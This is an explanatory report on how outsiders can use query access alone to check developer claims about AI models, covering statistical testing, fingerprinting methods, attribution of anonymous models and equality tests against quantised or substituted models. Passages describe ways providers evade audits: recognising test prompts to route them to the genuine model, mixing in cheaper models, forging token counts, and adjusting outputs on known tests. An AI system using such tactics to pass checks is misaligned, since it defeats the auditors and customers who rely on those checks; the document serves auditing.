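# Can outsiders verify developer claims about an AI model through query access alone?

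## What do developers claim, and what can an API user observe?

A large language model is a program that takes in text and writes more text, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its behaviour comes from its weights, the billions or trillions of numbers that training adjusts to make its output useful. Most frontier developers keep their weights on their own servers and sell access through an application programming interface, or API. A customer's software sends a prompt to a network address, called the endpoint, and receives a reply. The provider, which runs the endpoint, may be the developer, a cloud host or a reseller.

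Developers and providers also publish claims about which model serves a given API endpoint, how large it is, what text it was trained on, and how they made it safe. Most outsiders can check these claims only through query access, also called black-box access, which lets them send inputs and read outputs but not see the weights or training records. Professional evaluators often have no more access than this. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) describes black-box access as typical of most current third-party evaluations. How much query access can establish depends on the claim.

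### Five kinds of claim

Identity claims name the model behind an endpoint, and they are often more complicated than they look. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it announced in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. The claim "this endpoint serves Fable 5" was therefore true with a published exception. Different names also don't always mean different underlying models. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), the two current models in the title are one underlying model with different safeguards.

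An identity claim can therefore concern the weights alone or the whole system around them, including filters and fallback models. The blogger paddo (2026) recounts in *The Cage Is in the Table Now* that users in July thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent, until an outside benchmarking firm traced the change to a classifier that handed the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8. With the next version, Anthropic published scores for two configurations with identical weights, which differed by 5.1 points on one coding benchmark. A customer who saw only the scores could easily have taken the configurations for two different models.

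Construction claims cover a model's size, its architecture, the computing power used to train it, and whether the developer trained it from scratch or built it on another developer's model. NVIDIA, which hosts the Chinese model Kimi K3 but did not develop it, lists it at 2.8 trillion parameters (weights), of which 104 billion are active at a time. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in December 2026 that most of that year's Claude models took fewer than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train.

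Developers make claims about which data they included in training and which they left out. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reported that Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, says it cut hacking data from Kimi K3.1 Pro. Developers also make claims about safety training, which describe a procedure and its intended effect. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards good outputs, teaches models to be "helpful, honest, and harmless", among other things.

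The remaining claims are about measured behaviour, such as benchmark scores, refusal rates and error rates. API users are best placed to check these claims, but they can't check all of them. For example, Anthropic said that Fable 5's safeguards trigger in under 5% of sessions on average. A customer can count triggers in their own sessions, but the average covers all users' traffic, which only Anthropic sees.

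The most important distinction for verification is between claims about what a model does and claims about how its developer made it. The Moonshot announcement contains one of each. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports the claim about behaviour, that the new model is worse at offensive hacking. Anyone with access to the model can test this by giving it hacking tasks. But if it fails them all, the cause could be missing training data, safety training that taught the model to refuse, or a filter in front of it.

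Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, also point out that one training dataset or procedure can yield many different models, so even an auditor who holds the data cannot work out how the finished model behaves. Testing the finished model avoids that problem, but *Auditing AI*, by Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, notes that such a test covers only the results and not the process that produced them. Identity claims, which concern which weights are producing the replies right now, fall somewhere between the two sorts. Behaviour is decent evidence for these claims because two different sets of weights rarely behave alike on every prompt.

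### Levels of access

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard terms for how much an outsider can see. The table lists these terms beside the forms of access that outsiders get in practice.

| Access | What the outsider gets | Term in Casper and colleagues | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | Replies to prompts of the outsider's choice | Black-box | Test sets, hand-written attacks |
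| Text with log-probabilities | Also the probabilities the model gives to tokens | Grey-box | Attacks that use those probabilities as a guide |
| Fine-tuning interface | Further training on the outsider's own examples, without a copy of the weights | Between grey-box and white-box | A search for dormant abilities |
| Weights | The full model, including its internal activations and gradients | White-box | Gradient-based attacks, study of internal mechanisms |
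| Documents, data and staff | Code, training data, methods, internal test results | Outside-the-box | Checks on how the developer made the model |

Query access covers the first two rows. Casper and colleagues would count the second as grey-box, but the user still only sends prompts and reads outputs. The two differ greatly in practice. Suppose a model gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 after some prompt. An API that returns log-probabilities reports −1.20, the natural logarithm of 0.3, in a single call. With text alone, the user has to send the prompt repeatedly and count how often "yes" appears, and a hundred repeats still leave a typical error of about 0.05. Many APIs return no log-probabilities.

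Fine-tuning interfaces don't fit neatly into this scheme. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning as a white-box technique. An auditor can also do it with what they call de facto white-box access, which lets the auditor run any process on the model but not copy its weights. A commercial fine-tuning service permits much less. Cen and Alur place fine-tuning access between query access and full access to the weights.

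Outside-the-box access does not rank above the other kinds of access, because someone with every training log but no endpoint could read how the developer made the model but could not test it. It also varies in depth. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give employee-like access to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. It said it did this because it could not publish everything relevant to its safety work, some of which, "like compute or training information", is commercially sensitive. Days later Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) published a METR review under older terms, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They had worked from one internal document, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic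 in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw far more, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Readers therefore have to trust METR's account of what it saw, which may well be better than trusting Anthropic's, but the public still cannot verify it.

Casper and colleagues argue that query access is not enough for a rigorous audit, which is compatible with Cen and Alur's argument that any audit needs at least query access.

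### A check as a statistical test

Language models usually pick their tokens partly at random, so the same model can give different replies to the same prompt. One odd answer proves very little, so an auditor needs many answers and a rule, set in advance, for how odd they must be to count against the developer's claim.

Suppose an auditor has 100 questions that the genuine model answers correctly 90% of the time, and suspects that an endpoint is running a cheaper model that manages 80%. The null hypothesis, written $H_0$, is the starting presumption, in this case that the endpoint serves the genuine model. The alternative, $H_1$, is that it serves the cheaper one. The auditor will flag the endpoint if it gets 16 or more questions wrong. Two numbers describe how good this rule is:

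$$\text{false positive rate} = P(\text{flag} \mid H_0), \qquad \text{power} = P(\text{flag} \mid H_1)$$

If the questions are independent, the binomial distribution gives the test's false positive rate and its power. The genuine model scores low enough to fail the test by chance about 4% of the time, which is the false positive rate. The cheaper model fails about 87% of the time, which is the power. The test misses the cheaper model the other 13% of the time, which is the false negative rate. With 400 questions and a similar false positive rate, it misses the cheaper model less than once in a thousand tries.

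If the provider has only quantised the genuine model, storing its weights at lower numerical precision to save money, and accuracy has fallen from 90% to 88%, the same 100-question test detects the change about one time in seven. A test's power depends on the specific change being tested for, so a detection rate means little without a description of that change.

A threshold lower than 16 would catch more dishonest providers but also accuse more honest ones. Plotting power against the false positive rate for every possible threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic curve. Researchers often report the area under this curve (AUROC), which equals the chance that a random dishonest case looks more suspicious than a random honest one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect test gives 1. The 100-question test has an AUROC of about 0.98 against the cheaper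 model and about 0.67 against the quantised one.

AUROC is a convenient summary but a poor basis for an accusation, because it averages over thresholds that nobody would use. An accuser needs a very low false positive rate. If providers are cheating on 10 of 1,000 endpoints, a test with 90% power and a 5% false positive rate will flag about 9 of those endpoints and about 50 honest ones. An auditor who repeats that test every day on one honest endpoint should expect about 18 false alarms a year.

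Cen and Alur compare the null hypothesis to a legal presumption, which puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to overturn it. If the auditor presumes that a provider complies, the provider gains nothing by handing over evidence, but if the auditor presumes the opposite, the provider has to produce some. They also stress that a test can reject the null hypothesis but can never confirm it. If an endpoint passes the 100-question test, it probably isn't serving the 80% model, but the result doesn't prove that it serves the genuine one and is almost no evidence about quantisation.

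These calculations all relied on the genuine model's 90%, a figure the auditor could not get by querying the suspect endpoint. Cen and Alur note that neither error rate is defined until the auditor has some model of how the evidence arises. One way to get this is to measure normal behaviour directly on a reference model, meaning a trusted copy of the claimed model or trusted samples from it. The other is to design the test so that the null distribution is known from the start. For example, an author might pick one string at random from a million equally likely ones and hide it in a web page. A model never trained on any copy of that page has a one-in-a-million chance of rating that string the likeliest of the million, whatever the model is.

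With a good reference, tests can be very accurate. *KBF* (2026), which compares endpoints on facts at the edge of what the reference model can recall, detected all 155 substitutions in its experiments and raised no false alarms when an endpoint matched its reference. *Token Counts Are Not Model Lineage* (2026) tried to judge whether two endpoints were related when the auditor owned neither, using only the token counts in ordinary API metadata. Its method was perfect on the data used to develop it, but on new pairs, with the threshold frozen, its power fell to 0.50. The missing reference doesn't fully explain the drop, because token counts also carry less information than factual recall. Still, the drop is a good reason to distrust any accuracy figure from development data.

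### Whose word is in doubt

Where the reference comes from depends on who might be wrong.

An honest provider can serve a model incorrectly by mistake. Moonshot publishes the weights of its Kimi models, so many companies serve them, and users repeatedly reported strange benchmark scores. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of these cases to wrong decoding parameters, the settings that control how a model picks its next token. Further testing found widespread differences between other companies' endpoints and Moonshot's own. Moonshot then released a set of tests, with its official API's scores as the reference. One test is AIME2025, a set of competition mathematics problems on which the official API scored 98.4. Its long answers expose damage from quantisation that short tests miss. The full set of tests took about 15 hours on two eight-GPU servers. An honest provider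 has good reason to run the tests and fix any errors they reveal, and won't try to game them.

*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) documents deceptive model claims among unofficial resellers. An auditor can check a reseller by sending the same prompts to it and to the developer's own endpoint, which is a sound reference. But a reseller who recognises the test prompts can forward them to the genuine model and give everyone else a cheaper one, so the test prompts have to look like ordinary traffic. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know the tests in advance can likewise adjust a model's outputs on those cases.

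Claims are hardest to verify when the developer's own word is in doubt, because the trusted endpoint belongs to that developer. A test that compares Anthropic's endpoint with itself will pass whatever Anthropic is serving. Claims about training are even harder to check. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that outsiders have generally overestimated the computing power used to train Claude, a figure that laboratories usually keep secret. To test this with queries, an outsider would want to calibrate on Claude models whose training compute is known, but the only source for those figures is Anthropic.

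Anyone can run a copy of Kimi K3.1 Pro from its published weights and compare an endpoint with it. But checking the claim that Moonshot removed hacking data requires comparing the model with an otherwise identical one trained with that data included, which only Moonshot can make.

An outsider who correctly identifies a model may still need the developer to confirm it. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026) describes a protocol for identifying the model behind an endpoint when its developer has not disclosed it. The study could check its main case against the known model only after the official reveal, when four pairs of test prompts all showed the same difference of 75 tokens.

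In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR worked from a private version of the report and extensive non-public data, rather than from query access alone.

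## How can an outsider identify the model behind an API?

An outsider cannot reliably identify the model behind an endpoint by asking it. In *CAPTA*, Yan, Huang and Duan (2026) asked 25 current models ten times each and got the exact name in 20 of 250 replies. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered "gpt-4o-mini", the name of an OpenAI model, all ten times.

When asked what it is, a language model can only repeat a name from its training or its system prompt, the hidden instructions that the provider places before the user's text. A dishonest provider can put the advertised name in that prompt. Honest providers' models also misidentify themselves. *LLMmap* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) attributes many of these mistakes to training on text written by other developers' models, typically OpenAI's. SOLAR-10.7B, for example, gave its name as GPT-3. Other mistakes are plain errors, such as those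 of a small Google model that gave its name as Jasper, Codex or Google Assistant.

Asking a model what it is provides some information. In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025), four reasoning models named the right model family in 314 of 320 trials, but never the exact model. Asking might therefore help a customer who suspects that an API is serving another company's model, provided nobody has tampered with the system prompt, but it won't expose a cheaper model from the same family.

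Even a wrong answer helps identify a model if the model gives it reliably. When asked what model it is, Microsoft's Phi-3-mini outputs "GPT-4", while the larger Phi-3-medium correctly outputs "Phi", so anyone who knows this can tell the two apart. Fingerprinting likewise relies on replies that are characteristic of the model, whether or not they are true.

### Matching replies against a database

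LLMmap is an active fingerprinting method, in which the auditor picks prompts that bring out differences between models. A good prompt draws different replies from different models, but similar replies from the same model under different system prompts and sampling settings. Pasquini and colleagues gathered about 50 candidate prompts, searched for a combination that worked well together, and settled on eight. The candidates included questions about the model itself ("Who created you?"), sentences that mix several languages, and harmful requests, which models tend to refuse in their own stock phrases.

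Identification then works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the eight prompts and records the replies.
2. An off-the-shelf embedding model turns each prompt and each reply into a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A small neural network combines all of these into a single list of 384 numbers, the model's signature.
4. The auditor compares the signature with a database of signatures from known models and picks the nearest.

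Pasquini and colleagues trained the network used in the third step on replies from 42 models, each under 75 different configurations, to place signatures from the same model close together and signatures from different models far apart. When tested with system prompts that were not in its training data, it identified the right model 91% of the time. A simpler version that sorts replies directly into the 42 known classes was right 95.3% of the time.

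The database version lets anyone add a new model's signature without retraining the network. Accuracy on models added this way was 81%, which is probably the better guide to accuracy in practice because new models come out all the time. LLMmap also has trouble telling closely related models apart. It did worst on Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which it mostly confused with fine-tuned versions of the same model. When *Beyond QA Matching* (2026) used LLMmap to trace modified models to their parents, LLMmap's first choice was right in 5 of 22 cases.

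A provider can resist identification by replacing any reply that contains a model's name or a standard refusal. This cut LLMmap's accuracy by more than half, but switching to other kinds of prompt restored it. Even 30 ordinary requests from a public dataset, such as summarising a paragraph, gave about 90% accuracy, and a provider can't block those without breaking the service.

### When the true model is missing from the database

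A tool that matches an endpoint's signature to the nearest one in a database will return a name even if the endpoint runs a model newer than the database, and that name will be wrong. This closed-set problem makes headline accuracy figures look better than they are, because most of them assume that the true model is among the candidates. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* notes that LLMmap's released dataset covers 52 models from before July 2024, with almost none from Chinese developers.

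The usual way to handle models missing from the database is to reject matches that aren't close enough. Pasquini and colleagues added a classifier that judges whether a model is in the database, and it was right about 82% of the time. Yan and colleagues, who fingerprint models by their answers to multiple-choice questions, tested rejection thresholds with 20 models in the database and 5 outside it. A lenient threshold rejected 80% of the unlisted models and still identified 98.6% of the listed ones. A stricter one rejected 94.5% of the unlisted models, but correct identifications fell to 89.8%. Unlisted models were easier to detect when the database held only five models, presumably because a model is less likely to resemble one of five than one of twenty.

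An unexpected match is therefore decent evidence that an endpoint doesn't behave like the advertised model, but much weaker evidence that it runs the matched model. This matters for audits that use LLMmap to check resellers.

### Fingerprints from single words

Language models are even worse than people at picking random numbers. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, used this weakness to fingerprint 165 models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. The ten tasks included naming a random number from 1 to 100, a random colour, a favourite colour or a city, and flipping a coin. Each task was in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic, which gave 40 combinations, or probe cells. Bruckner put each cell to most models 30 times and asked for one-word replies. The 326,047 replies cost $34.44 in total.

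The fingerprint is the distribution of answers in each cell. To compare two distributions $P$ and $Q$, Bruckner uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far each is from their average $M$:

$$\text{JSD}(P, Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x P(x)\log_2\frac{P(x)}{M(x)} + \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_x Q(x)\log_2\frac{Q(x)}{M(x)}, \qquad M = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)$$

It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no answer in common. On the English number task, GPT-4o spread its answers over 42, 37 and 57, while Qwen3-Max answered 42 every single time. Suppose, for easy arithmetic, that GPT-4o picks 42 half the time and the other two a quarter each. The average distribution then gives 42 a probability of 0.75 and the others 0.125 each, so

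$$\text{JSD} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(0.5\log_2\tfrac{0.5}{0.75} + 2 \times 0.25\log_2\tfrac{0.25}{0.125}\right) + \tfrac{1}{2}\log_2\tfrac{1}{0.75} \approx 0.10 + 0.21 = 0.31$$

Chance alone produces much smaller values. If one batch of 20 answers from a model splits 10, 5 and 5 and the next splits 8, 6 and 6, their divergence is about 0.007. Real data are noisier. In Bruckner's census, the median divergence in a cell was 0.075 between two halves of one model's answers and 0.489 between different models.

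To check a claimed identity, the auditor averages the divergence over many cells and flags the endpoint if the average is above a threshold. Bruckner reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false positive and false negative rates are equal. It was 7.3% with all 40 cells, 10.6% with eight cells (about 120 queries) and 23.3% with one. That is impressive for a test that needs so few queries, but it isn't good enough to support an accusation, because if few endpoints are dishonest, most of the flagged ones will be honest.

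The 7.3% also comes from favourable conditions, since the honest cases compared two halves of the same data collection. When the reference came from a different provider, the AUROC fell from 0.971 to 0.880. Some of that fall may have occurred because some providers were serving altered models. Of 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, ten were further apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Bruckner points out that updated weights or openly permitted quantisation could also explain such gaps.

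Fingerprints also give some evidence of a model's family. Bruckner gave each model the family label of its nearest neighbour and was right 59.5% of the time, against 18.4% by chance. Accuracy varied by family. Every model labelled as GLM, a family from the Chinese developer Zhipu, was one, but fewer than half of those labelled as Gemini were. The strangest match was between Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own model, and an open-weight Qwen model. The distance between them was 0.141, almost the same as the typical distance of 0.140 between two samples of the same model.

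The study's largest gap is that it doesn't cover models with reasoning turned on. Bruckner switched hidden reasoning off and excluded models that don't allow this, because a model that reasons before naming a number may produce a quite different distribution. Bruckner also excluded flagship endpoints that used 40 to 60 tokens to produce a one-word answer without showing any reasoning.

Multiple-choice questions can reveal more per answer if the options are well chosen. Yan and colleagues asked four models to choose a token for a board game, and all four picked the meeple, a small wooden figure, 20 times out of 20. When that option was removed, the models split almost perfectly, each favoring a different token among the knight, the thimble, the cone and the car. Using ten questions refined this way, the researchers identified 25 models with 99% average accuracy. That isn't directly comparable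 with Bruckner's error rate, because choosing the best of 25 known candidates is easier than deciding whether a single claim is true.

### Writing style, adaptive questions and planted marks

Passive methods need no special prompts, so the provider has no test prompt to recognise. A classifier learns each model's writing style from text that users already have. Bruckner cites one, by Sun and colleagues, that correctly identified which of five models wrote a full chat reply 97% of the time. However, the classifier needs long replies, and a system prompt that dictates a style can presumably mislead it.

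Fixed prompts have a more basic problem, which is that many commercial services refuse to discuss anything outside their own business. A medical assistant may not answer a question about bombs or about its creator. Li, Zhang and Meng (2026), in *AdaptPrint*, found that a standard off-topic filter rejected LLMmap's prompts in 133 of 144 cases. Their own method starts with a question that fits the service and then builds on the reply:

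- It puts the same question to every candidate model.
- It gives each candidate the opening part of the service's reply to continue, and compares the result with the rest of the real reply.
- It puts a follow-up question to the service and to every candidate, with the earlier exchange included.

In each case, the method scores similarity in meaning and wording, and it picks the candidate with the highest total. The second and third steps work because a long stretch of the model's own text constrains what comes next, so the hidden system prompt has less influence.

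AdaptPrint's first choice was right 80.6% of the time with 27 candidate models and 18 system prompts, against 36.6% for LLMmap. Much of that gap comes from LLMmap's reference signatures, which Li and colleagues had collected under a single general system prompt. With signatures from many system prompts and a shorter list of 12 candidates, LLMmap reached 57.4% and AdaptPrint 87.0%. AdaptPrint costs about $0.044 per target, but it relies on one model answering every query, so a service that sends different questions to different models could cause errors.

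A model's owner can also plant a fingerprint before release. Older fingerprinting methods trained the model to give a secret response to a secret prompt, and these fingerprints break easily. On one 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, ordinary fine-tuning reduced one such method's success from 100% to zero. The method in *From Bits to Beliefs* (Hong, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead spreads a 64-bit signature over 192 ordinary questions with two acceptable answers each. The owner edits the model to switch its answer on about half of them, then reads the 192 answers as an error-correcting code. The code groups the answers into 24 blocks of eight, and the owner can still recover the signature if any eight blocks are wrong. The signature survived fine-tuning, merging with other models, pruning and quantisation on all three models tested.

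The owner has to register the secret before release. Otherwise, as Hong and colleagues explain, a false claimant could query any model and then choose a way of reading its answers that produces whatever signature they like. Owners who don't want to alter their model can use their access to its weights to find prompts that push it, and models derived from it, towards an unlikely answer. *Targeted Counterfactual Fingerprinting for Black-Box LLM Ownership Verification* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.986 for this method.

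| Method | Who can use it | What they need | After a model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLMmap | Any API user | Signatures of the candidate models | Add a new signature |
| Single-word answers | Any API user, if hidden reasoning can be switched off | Trusted samples from the claimed model | Collect new samples |
| Style classifier | Anyone with enough of the model's text | Labelled text from each candidate | Retrain on new text |
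| AdaptPrint | Any API user | Live access to every candidate | Add the new version to the candidates |
| Planted fingerprint | The model's owner | The secret, and the weights before release | Check that the mark survives, or plant it again |

System prompts affect all the behavioural methods to some degree. OpenClaw, a popular program for running AI agents, adds a warning that outside content is untrustworthy. With this warning, Yan and colleagues' accuracy on Claude Sonnet 5 fell to 67.1% with ten answers, but recovered to 96.5% with 30. Sampling settings matter less if the auditor combines several questions. Raising the temperature to 1.0, which makes a model's choices more random, lowered Yan and colleagues' accuracy by 6.8 percentage points on single questions but by only 2.7 on sets of five.

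Updates are harder to handle because an unannounced update can look exactly like a substitution. A new reference costs only about $5 to $17 per model with Yan and colleagues' method, but the auditor has to know that a new version exists and have a trusted source for it.

### Models released without a name

Developers sometimes hide a model's identity. *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* counts 20 of these "stealth" releases in 2025 and 2026. One of them, Ox Alpha, appeared on OpenRouter on August 20, 2026, and users tried about 300 times to make it reveal its origin but got no credible answer. The paper's protocol therefore relies mainly on technical details that don't depend on what the model writes.

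The first step is to check archived web pages for the specifications the platform listed at launch, since these can change later. Ox Alpha's listed context window (the amount of text it can handle at once) and maximum output length matched only 6 of the 422 models in OpenRouter's catalogue.

The next step uses the token counts that APIs report for billing. An endpoint's count is the length of its hidden system prompt plus the length of the user's prompt, so if two endpoints split text into tokens the same way, their counts should differ by a constant, whatever the user sends. Ox Alpha's count was 75 tokens higher than those of GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 on every usable prompt. Three unrelated models also showed a constant or nearly constant gap on short prompts, but the gap varied on longer ones. Behavioural tests come last, and one was misleading because Ox Alpha's knowledge of recent events pointed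 to an older GLM model.

By August 23 the evidence favoured Zhipu's GLM-5.3 line. Three days later Zhipu revealed that Ox Alpha was GLM-5.3-Flash, a new variant with a different architecture. The protocol had the right line but had not predicted the variant, and it could hardly have done so because the catalogue it matched against didn't yet list it. This is the protocol's only blind success so far, and the author did not publish a timestamped prediction beforehand.

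A dishonest provider can forge token counts. In a controlled test, the author served a Kimi model under the name GLM-5.3 and rewrote its token counts to match GLM-5.3's. The disguised model passed the token test but gave its name as Kimi when asked. A more careful forger would also have put a false name in the system prompt.

The protocol can also return "cannot attribute", whereas a closed-set method has to guess. It did so for a model called Aurora, whose context window size was too common to narrow down the candidates. Another model, Big Pickle, had been anonymous for more than eight months by late August 2026. Its endpoint didn't provide usable token counts, so the author could only guess, with low to medium confidence, that it was GLM-5 or GLM-5.1.

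## How can an outsider test whether an endpoint serves the exact model claimed?

A provider might serve a version of the advertised model that it has quantised, lightly fine-tuned or updated without telling anyone. Fingerprinting is poorly suited to catching such changes because most fingerprints are designed to survive them. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) trained text classifiers to distinguish four open-weight models from their 8-bit quantised versions. The classifiers' accuracy ranged from 48.7% to 51.7%, no better than guessing. The same kind of classifier easily tells unrelated models apart.

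Comparing replies word for word doesn't work. Even with greedy decoding, where the model always picks its likeliest token, Cai and colleagues found that commercial APIs never exactly matched a local copy of the same model across 100 prompts. Rounding differences between machines can change one token, and the model then generates the rest of the reply from different text. Benchmark scores are too coarse to help. Llama-3-70B scored 78.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits.

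An equality test avoids both problems by comparing the distribution of an endpoint's replies with the distribution of a reference model's replies.

### Comparing two samples of replies

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) sets out the standard method. The auditor repeatedly sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a reference model, with the same sampling settings, and tests whether both sets of replies could have come from one distribution. In the paper's main experiments, each test used 25 prompts that asked the model to continue a Wikipedia snippet in at most 50 tokens.

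If $P$ is the reference model's distribution of replies and $Q$ is the endpoint's, the test measures the distance between them with the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim P}[k(y,y')] + \mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim P,\,y'\sim Q}[k(y,y')]$$

The kernel $k$ scores how similar two replies to the same prompt are. Gao and colleagues got the best results from a simple kernel that counts the positions at which both replies have the same token. The first two terms are the average similarity within each sample, and the third is twice the average similarity between the samples. If the distributions are the same, the terms cancel and the MMD is zero.

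Suppose the prompt asks for a coin flip, and the genuine model outputs heads 50% of the time while the endpoint outputs heads 90% of the time. Two genuine replies match with probability 0.5, two endpoint replies with probability 0.82, and one reply from each with probability 0.5. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.32.

With a limited number of replies, the estimated MMD is rarely exactly zero, even if the endpoint serves the claimed model. The auditor therefore needs a p-value, the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two distributions are the same. To get one from a permutation test, the auditor pools the replies to each prompt, splits them at random into two new groups, and recalculates the MMD. After perhaps 1,000 shuffles, the p-value is the share that gave an MMD at least as large as the original.

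Gao and colleagues tried this on five open-weight models that they had quantised or watermarked (given a hidden statistical pattern that identifies their text). With ten replies per prompt and a 5% false positive rate, the test had a median power of 77.4%. It was much weaker when the only change was from 32-bit to 16-bit weights. It also detected light fine-tuning more than half the time after a single pass through 1,000 training examples, even when those examples were computer code and the test prompts were from Wikipedia. An auditor therefore doesn't need to guess what the provider trained the model on.

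Numerical precision complicates the test because many people would consider a 16-bit copy of a model honest. When Gao and colleagues audited commercial endpoints, they flagged an endpoint only if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit reference. This rule protects honest providers but makes the test somewhat less powerful. They flagged 11 of the 31 endpoints.

### One API call per prompt

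Customers rarely send the same prompt ten times, so a dishonest provider could recognise the test. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, designed a test that sends each prompt to the endpoint only once and does the repetition on a local copy of the model:

1. The auditor sends the endpoint an ordinary prompt, taken from a dataset of real users' conversations.
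2. The auditor runs the same prompt 100 times on the local copy.
3. The local copy scores all 101 replies by how surprising their tokens are. Each token gets a rank, which is 1 if the local copy considered it the likeliest next token, 2 if the second likeliest, and so on. The score is the average logarithm of these ranks.
4. The auditor records the share of local replies that scored lower than the endpoint's reply, breaking ties at random.

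If the endpoint runs the same model, its reply is just another draw from the same distribution, so this share is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Over 100 prompts the shares should spread out evenly. A different model's replies might bunch near 1 because the local copy finds them surprising. The Cramér–von Mises test measures how uneven the shares are. The auditor sorts the $n$ shares from smallest to largest and labels them $s_1$ to $s_n$. With perfectly even spacing, the $j$-th share would be $(j-\tfrac12)/n$. The test adds up the squared gaps between the real and the even positions, plus a small constant:

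$$W = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(s_j - \frac{j-\tfrac12}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Zhu and colleagues compared this test with the MMD test, with 100 API calls for each test. They varied the share of replies from a quantised model between 0% and 100%, and averaged each test's power over that range. A test that flagged 5% of endpoints regardless of which model they served would score 0.05.

| Quantised model | Rank-based test | MMD test |
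|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

The rank-based test is better at detecting 4-bit quantisation, but neither test detects 8-bit quantisation well. Larger changes are easier to detect. The rank-based test scored between 0.858 and 0.895 when the provider had added a hidden system prompt that disabled the model's safety training.

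The method's main limitation is that the auditor needs a local copy that reports token probabilities. This rules out closed models such as Claude, for which the developer's own API has to be the reference. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) ask an endpoint five questions, 50 times each. Each question has a fixed set of answers, such as letters or colours. They compare the answer counts with those from 1,000 stored replies per question from the official API, using a chi-squared test for each question and combining the five p-values. In trials with 16 current models, the test separated every pair, including models from the same family. It made the right decision more than 99.5% of the time for each of the four claimed models they studied in detail, and an audit cost less than five cents. However, these trials replaced one model with another, which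 is much easier to detect than quantisation, and a provider could learn to recognise five fixed questions.

### When only some replies come from the substitute

A provider can also mix models, sending some requests to the genuine model and the rest to a cheaper one. Cai and colleagues tested the MMD method against random mixing with 8-bit quantised copies. On smaller models, its power was below 0.2 even when every reply came from the quantised copy. On larger models, its power started higher but fell to about 0.05 when the quantised copy supplied 20% of the replies, so the test flagged the dishonest provider no more often than an honest one.

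Gao and colleagues' 77.4% is a median over several kinds of change, including watermarking and 4-bit quantisation, which may partly explain why these results look much worse. Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest that 8-bit copies are unusually hard to detect.

Mixing weakens the test so much because the MMD is a squared distance. If a share $q$ of replies comes from a substitute with distribution $A$, the endpoint's distribution is

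$$Q = (1-q)P + qA, \qquad \text{so} \qquad Q - P = q(A-P)$$

and therefore

$$\mathrm{MMD}(P,Q) = q^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,A)$$

In the coin example, if only a quarter of replies come from the model that returns heads 90% of the time, the endpoint returns heads 60% of the time. The MMD then falls from 0.32 to 0.02, a sixteenth as large.

For an honest endpoint, the estimated MMD varies around zero by an amount proportional to $1/N$, where $N$ is the number of replies. To be detectable above this noise, $q^2\,\mathrm{MMD}(P,A)$ must exceed some multiple of $1/N$, so the number of replies needed grows roughly as $1/q^2$. With 20% substitution ($q = 0.2$), the auditor needs about 25 times as many replies as with full substitution.

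Accuracy tests follow the same rule. In the earlier example, the genuine model scored 90% and the cheaper one 80%. The table shows roughly how many questions the auditor needs to keep that test's 87% power and 4% false positive rate when the provider mixes the two models.

| Share of requests sent to the cheaper model | Overall accuracy | Questions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 80% | 95 |
| 50% | 85% | 340 |
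| 10% | 89% | 7,700 |
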